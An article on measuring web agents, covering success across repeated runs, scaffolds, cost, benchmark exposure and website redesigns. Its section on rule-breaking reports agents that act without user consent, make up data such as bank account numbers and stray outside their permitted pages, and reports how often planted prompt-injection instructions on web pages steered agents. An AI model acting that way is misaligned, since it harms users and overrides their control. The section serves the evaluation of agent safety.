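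The average success rate on a benchmark doesn't determine how many tasks an agent can complete three times in a row. Suppose two agents each average 60%. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, so it completes 60% of them three times in a row. The other has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task, so it completes only about 22% (0.6³) three times in a row. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but has to check the second agent's work every time.

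Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate the figure from repeated runs of each task. They calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, then average this share over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, which gives 40%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which would give 51% in this example. This method tends to overestimate reliability when there are few runs.

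In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran each of their web agents three times. The table shows the results on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks for their plain agent, which had no memory or saved skills.

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
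| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

Hajimiri and colleagues found that the overall success rate typically varied by only one or two points between runs, but the outcome changed on 12% to 19% of the tasks. A plain agent could also beat an agent with a memory in one run and lose to it in another.

Overall rates can be just as stable on live websites. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests of two models three times, and the standard deviation of the success rates never exceeded 1.4 points. The agents may still have completed different tasks each time.

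Inconsistency becomes more visible with more attempts. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 70.2% and completed 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts.

Removing the randomness in how models choose words made two small models more consistent but a third less so. Clearer instructions helped more reliably. They raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the original tasks had several reasonable interpretations, and the checker accepted only one. But the researchers used the checker's code to write the clearer instructions, so clarifications from users might help less.

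Repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of tasks. Running 20 tasks five times gives 100 results, but they cover only 20 tasks.

### One model in two scaffolds

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how much a model's success rate depends on the scaffold. Its researchers ran the same models on Online-Mind2Web with two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. The table gives some of the success rates.

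| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

Three of the four OpenAI models in the table did better with SeeAct, while GPT-4.1 and both Claude models did better with Browser Use.

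GPT-5 scores 5.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with the SeeAct scaffold but 8 points lower with Browser Use. Each result comes from one run on 300 tasks, so the first gap could be due to chance and the second is borderline. But the gap shifts by 13.7 points between the two scaffolds, and chance would usually produce a shift of at most about 11 points if the four results are independent. The choice of scaffold therefore probably affects which of these models looks better.

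A shared scaffold gives every model the same conditions but may suit some models better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 56.3% with Anthropic's own tools in Xue and colleagues' test. To rank models, researchers should test each one in several scaffolds, including the one its developer recommends. If they report only each model's best result, they should choose its scaffold on a separate set of tasks, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Someone choosing a product can simply test the whole product.

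All of these models are from 2025, and the leaderboard has stopped adding new ones while its researchers work on measuring reliability. Newer results suggest that scaffolds still matter, at least on long tasks. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the model does everything through terminal commands and requests a screenshot only when it needs one. GPT-5.4 completed 77.5% of Odysseys tasks in this scaffold and 33.5% in a conventional agent. On Online-Mind2Web, where most tasks are much shorter, the rates were 88.1% and 83.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers took both conventional-agent figures from earlier papers, so differences other than the scaffold may have contributed.

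### What each success costs

Developers can often raise a success rate by paying for more reasoning. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on everyday online work at several reasoning-effort settings. The model passed 29.9% of tasks at low effort and 45.5% at maximum effort. A comparison between one model at maximum effort and another at a lower setting therefore reflects the amount of reasoning as well as ability.

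Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5 completed 24.2% of ClawBench tasks at a cost of $0.64 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% but cost 12 times as much, about $7.70 per task. The cost per completed task was therefore about $2.60 for GLM-5 and $23 for Claude. Each additional success from switching to Claude costs about $77 ($7.04 more per task, divided by the 0.091 increase in success rate). That could be worthwhile for a job application, but probably not for a meeting poll.

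The Princeton leaderboard also lists costs, but some are wrong. According to a notice it posted on 5 October 2026, its software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported costs and token counts of the affected models. These figures have not yet been recalculated. The listed costs also leave out the discounts developers get when a model reuses stored text.

Only large differences in cost are therefore informative. GPT-5 cost $171 for the whole benchmark with SeeAct and $736 with Browser Use. Even if only the Browser Use figure is double the true cost, Browser Use would still have cost $368, so SeeAct was cheaper with this model, and it was also more successful. GPT-4.1 cost $271 with SeeAct and $237 with Browser Use, which is too close to show which scaffold was cheaper.

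The number of steps can be misleading too. Jang and colleagues measure efficiency on Odysseys as the share of a task's requirements that an agent meets per step. GPT-5.4 mini scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (1.12% against 1.06%), although it completed only 10.5% of the tasks and Opus completed 44.5%. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 42 steps and Opus 81, so an agent can look efficient because it stops early.

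Spending more doesn't always raise the success rate. Hajimiri and colleagues gave their plain agent 15 steps per task and compared it with three agents that had 10 steps plus a memory or a library of skills. The table gives results with Gemini 3 Flash on 655 WebArena tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% | 107,300 |
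| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The plain agent used the fewest tokens partly because a program removed duplicate text from its accessibility trees. It also had the highest average success rate with the two other models. Even with 10 steps and no duplicate removal, it averaged about 41% with Gemini 3 Flash. The gains that these memory systems' developers reported with older models may therefore not carry over to newer ones. Hajimiri and colleagues note that memory could still help when later tasks depend on information from many earlier ones, which is rare in WebArena.

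A success rate also leaves out how long an agent takes. The three agents tested in *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) took about four minutes per task on average. A slow agent may be fine for work that can run overnight, but not for someone waiting to book a table.

### Tasks completed by breaking the rules

Most benchmarks check whether an agent reached the goal and ignore what else it did. Levy and colleagues added rules to 375 tasks on GitLab, a shop's administration pages and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. For example, an agent has to ask before deleting a customer record, must not invent a bank account number when filing expenses, and may not open pages outside its area of work. The agent receives the rules at every step. The benchmark then reports a stricter rate:

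**completion under policy = tasks completed without breaking any rule ÷ tasks attempted**

Three agents using GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. In most violations, the agent acted without the user's consent or did something the instructions did not support, such as making up data. The share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for those with the most rules, while the total share completed hardly changed.

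The 24.3% comes from a lenient measure that counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. When Levy and colleagues required three successful attempts without any violations, the agents' rates were between 2% and 5%. Some violations may be due only to wording, because the checker compares an agent's request for permission with a fixed template, though it allows small differences.

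*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on part of the same benchmark. The agent completed 17.5% of tasks, and 14.2% without a violation. This overall gap is smaller, but the gap varied widely between applications. On GitLab, every completed task followed the rules. On SuiteCRM, the agent completed 20.5% of tasks but only 5.1% within the rules, so about three-quarters of its successes there broke at least one rule.

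Agents can also cause harm by following instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page. When Chen and colleagues tested such attacks, GPT-5.4 mini did what the attacker wanted in 20% of cases.

A change that raises the success rate can make this problem worse. Giving the agent a library of functions learned with Agent Skill Induction raised its completion rate on ST-WebAgentBench from 17.5% to 23.2%. With such a library, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 20% to 77.5%. With Chen and colleagues' own system, which stores warnings and conditions with each skill, the agent completed more tasks and only 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues have an interest in that comparison, but the result for the ordinary library is still a good reason to measure safety and success together.

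### Tasks the agent may have seen before

The tasks of most major benchmarks are public. The Princeton leaderboard, for instance, links to the full list for Online-Mind2Web. Developers can tune their agents on these tasks, and a model's training data may accidentally include the tasks and their solutions. The leaderboard encrypts its recordings of agents' runs, which should make such accidental inclusion less likely.

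An agent might also find the correct answers during the test, so Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from them. Isolation matters more now that coding agents can read a site's source code. Yuan and colleagues therefore encrypt the data on their generated websites and disguise the code.

Nobody appears to have measured how many points web agents gain from exposure to test tasks. A direct test would compare an agent's results on public tasks with its results on unpublished ones of the same difficulty. Agents score lower on newer benchmarks than on older ones, but exposure may not be the reason, because the newer tasks are often harder.

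Training an agent on the websites used in the test is a milder form of exposure, and it isn't necessarily a fault. A company that wants an agent for its own staff portal has good reason to train it there. But the resulting success rate may not apply to other websites, or even to the same portal after a redesign.

### Other websites and other designs

An average can hide large differences between websites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) found that OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 91.1% of tasks on a jobs site but 66.7% on a housing site. Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the kind of work. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini scored 73.8% at finding and analysing information, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.5%. On business processes, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher, with 66.4% to GPT-5 mini's 50.4%.

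Redesigning a website can change an agent's success rate on it. To measure this, Ishmam and Marino built TimeWarp with six designs of each site. Some of the oldest designs put the search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design.

Agents were much less consistent across designs, especially when they relied on images. When Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open-weight model, received screenshots with numbered boxes, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on its worst design to 21.4% on its best. When it read the accessibility tree instead, its rates ranged from 19.4% to 27.5%. The designs differ greatly in appearance but less in their underlying text.

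Training on a single design made a text-based agent more fragile. The table gives success rates for Qwen3 4B before and after training on the oldest design.

| Design | Before training | After training on the oldest design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 5 (modern) | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| 6 (minimal) | 23.0% | 12.9% |

Testing only on the oldest design would have shown a one-point gain, but not that the agent lost about half its successes on the last two designs. Training on several designs worked much better. After training on the first five, the model completed 29.7% of tasks in the sixth, which it had not seen.

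Ishmam and Marino tested only small open-weight models, which completed few tasks in any design. The leading models of late 2026 may handle a redesign much better, but a success rate measured on one version of a website can't show whether they do.
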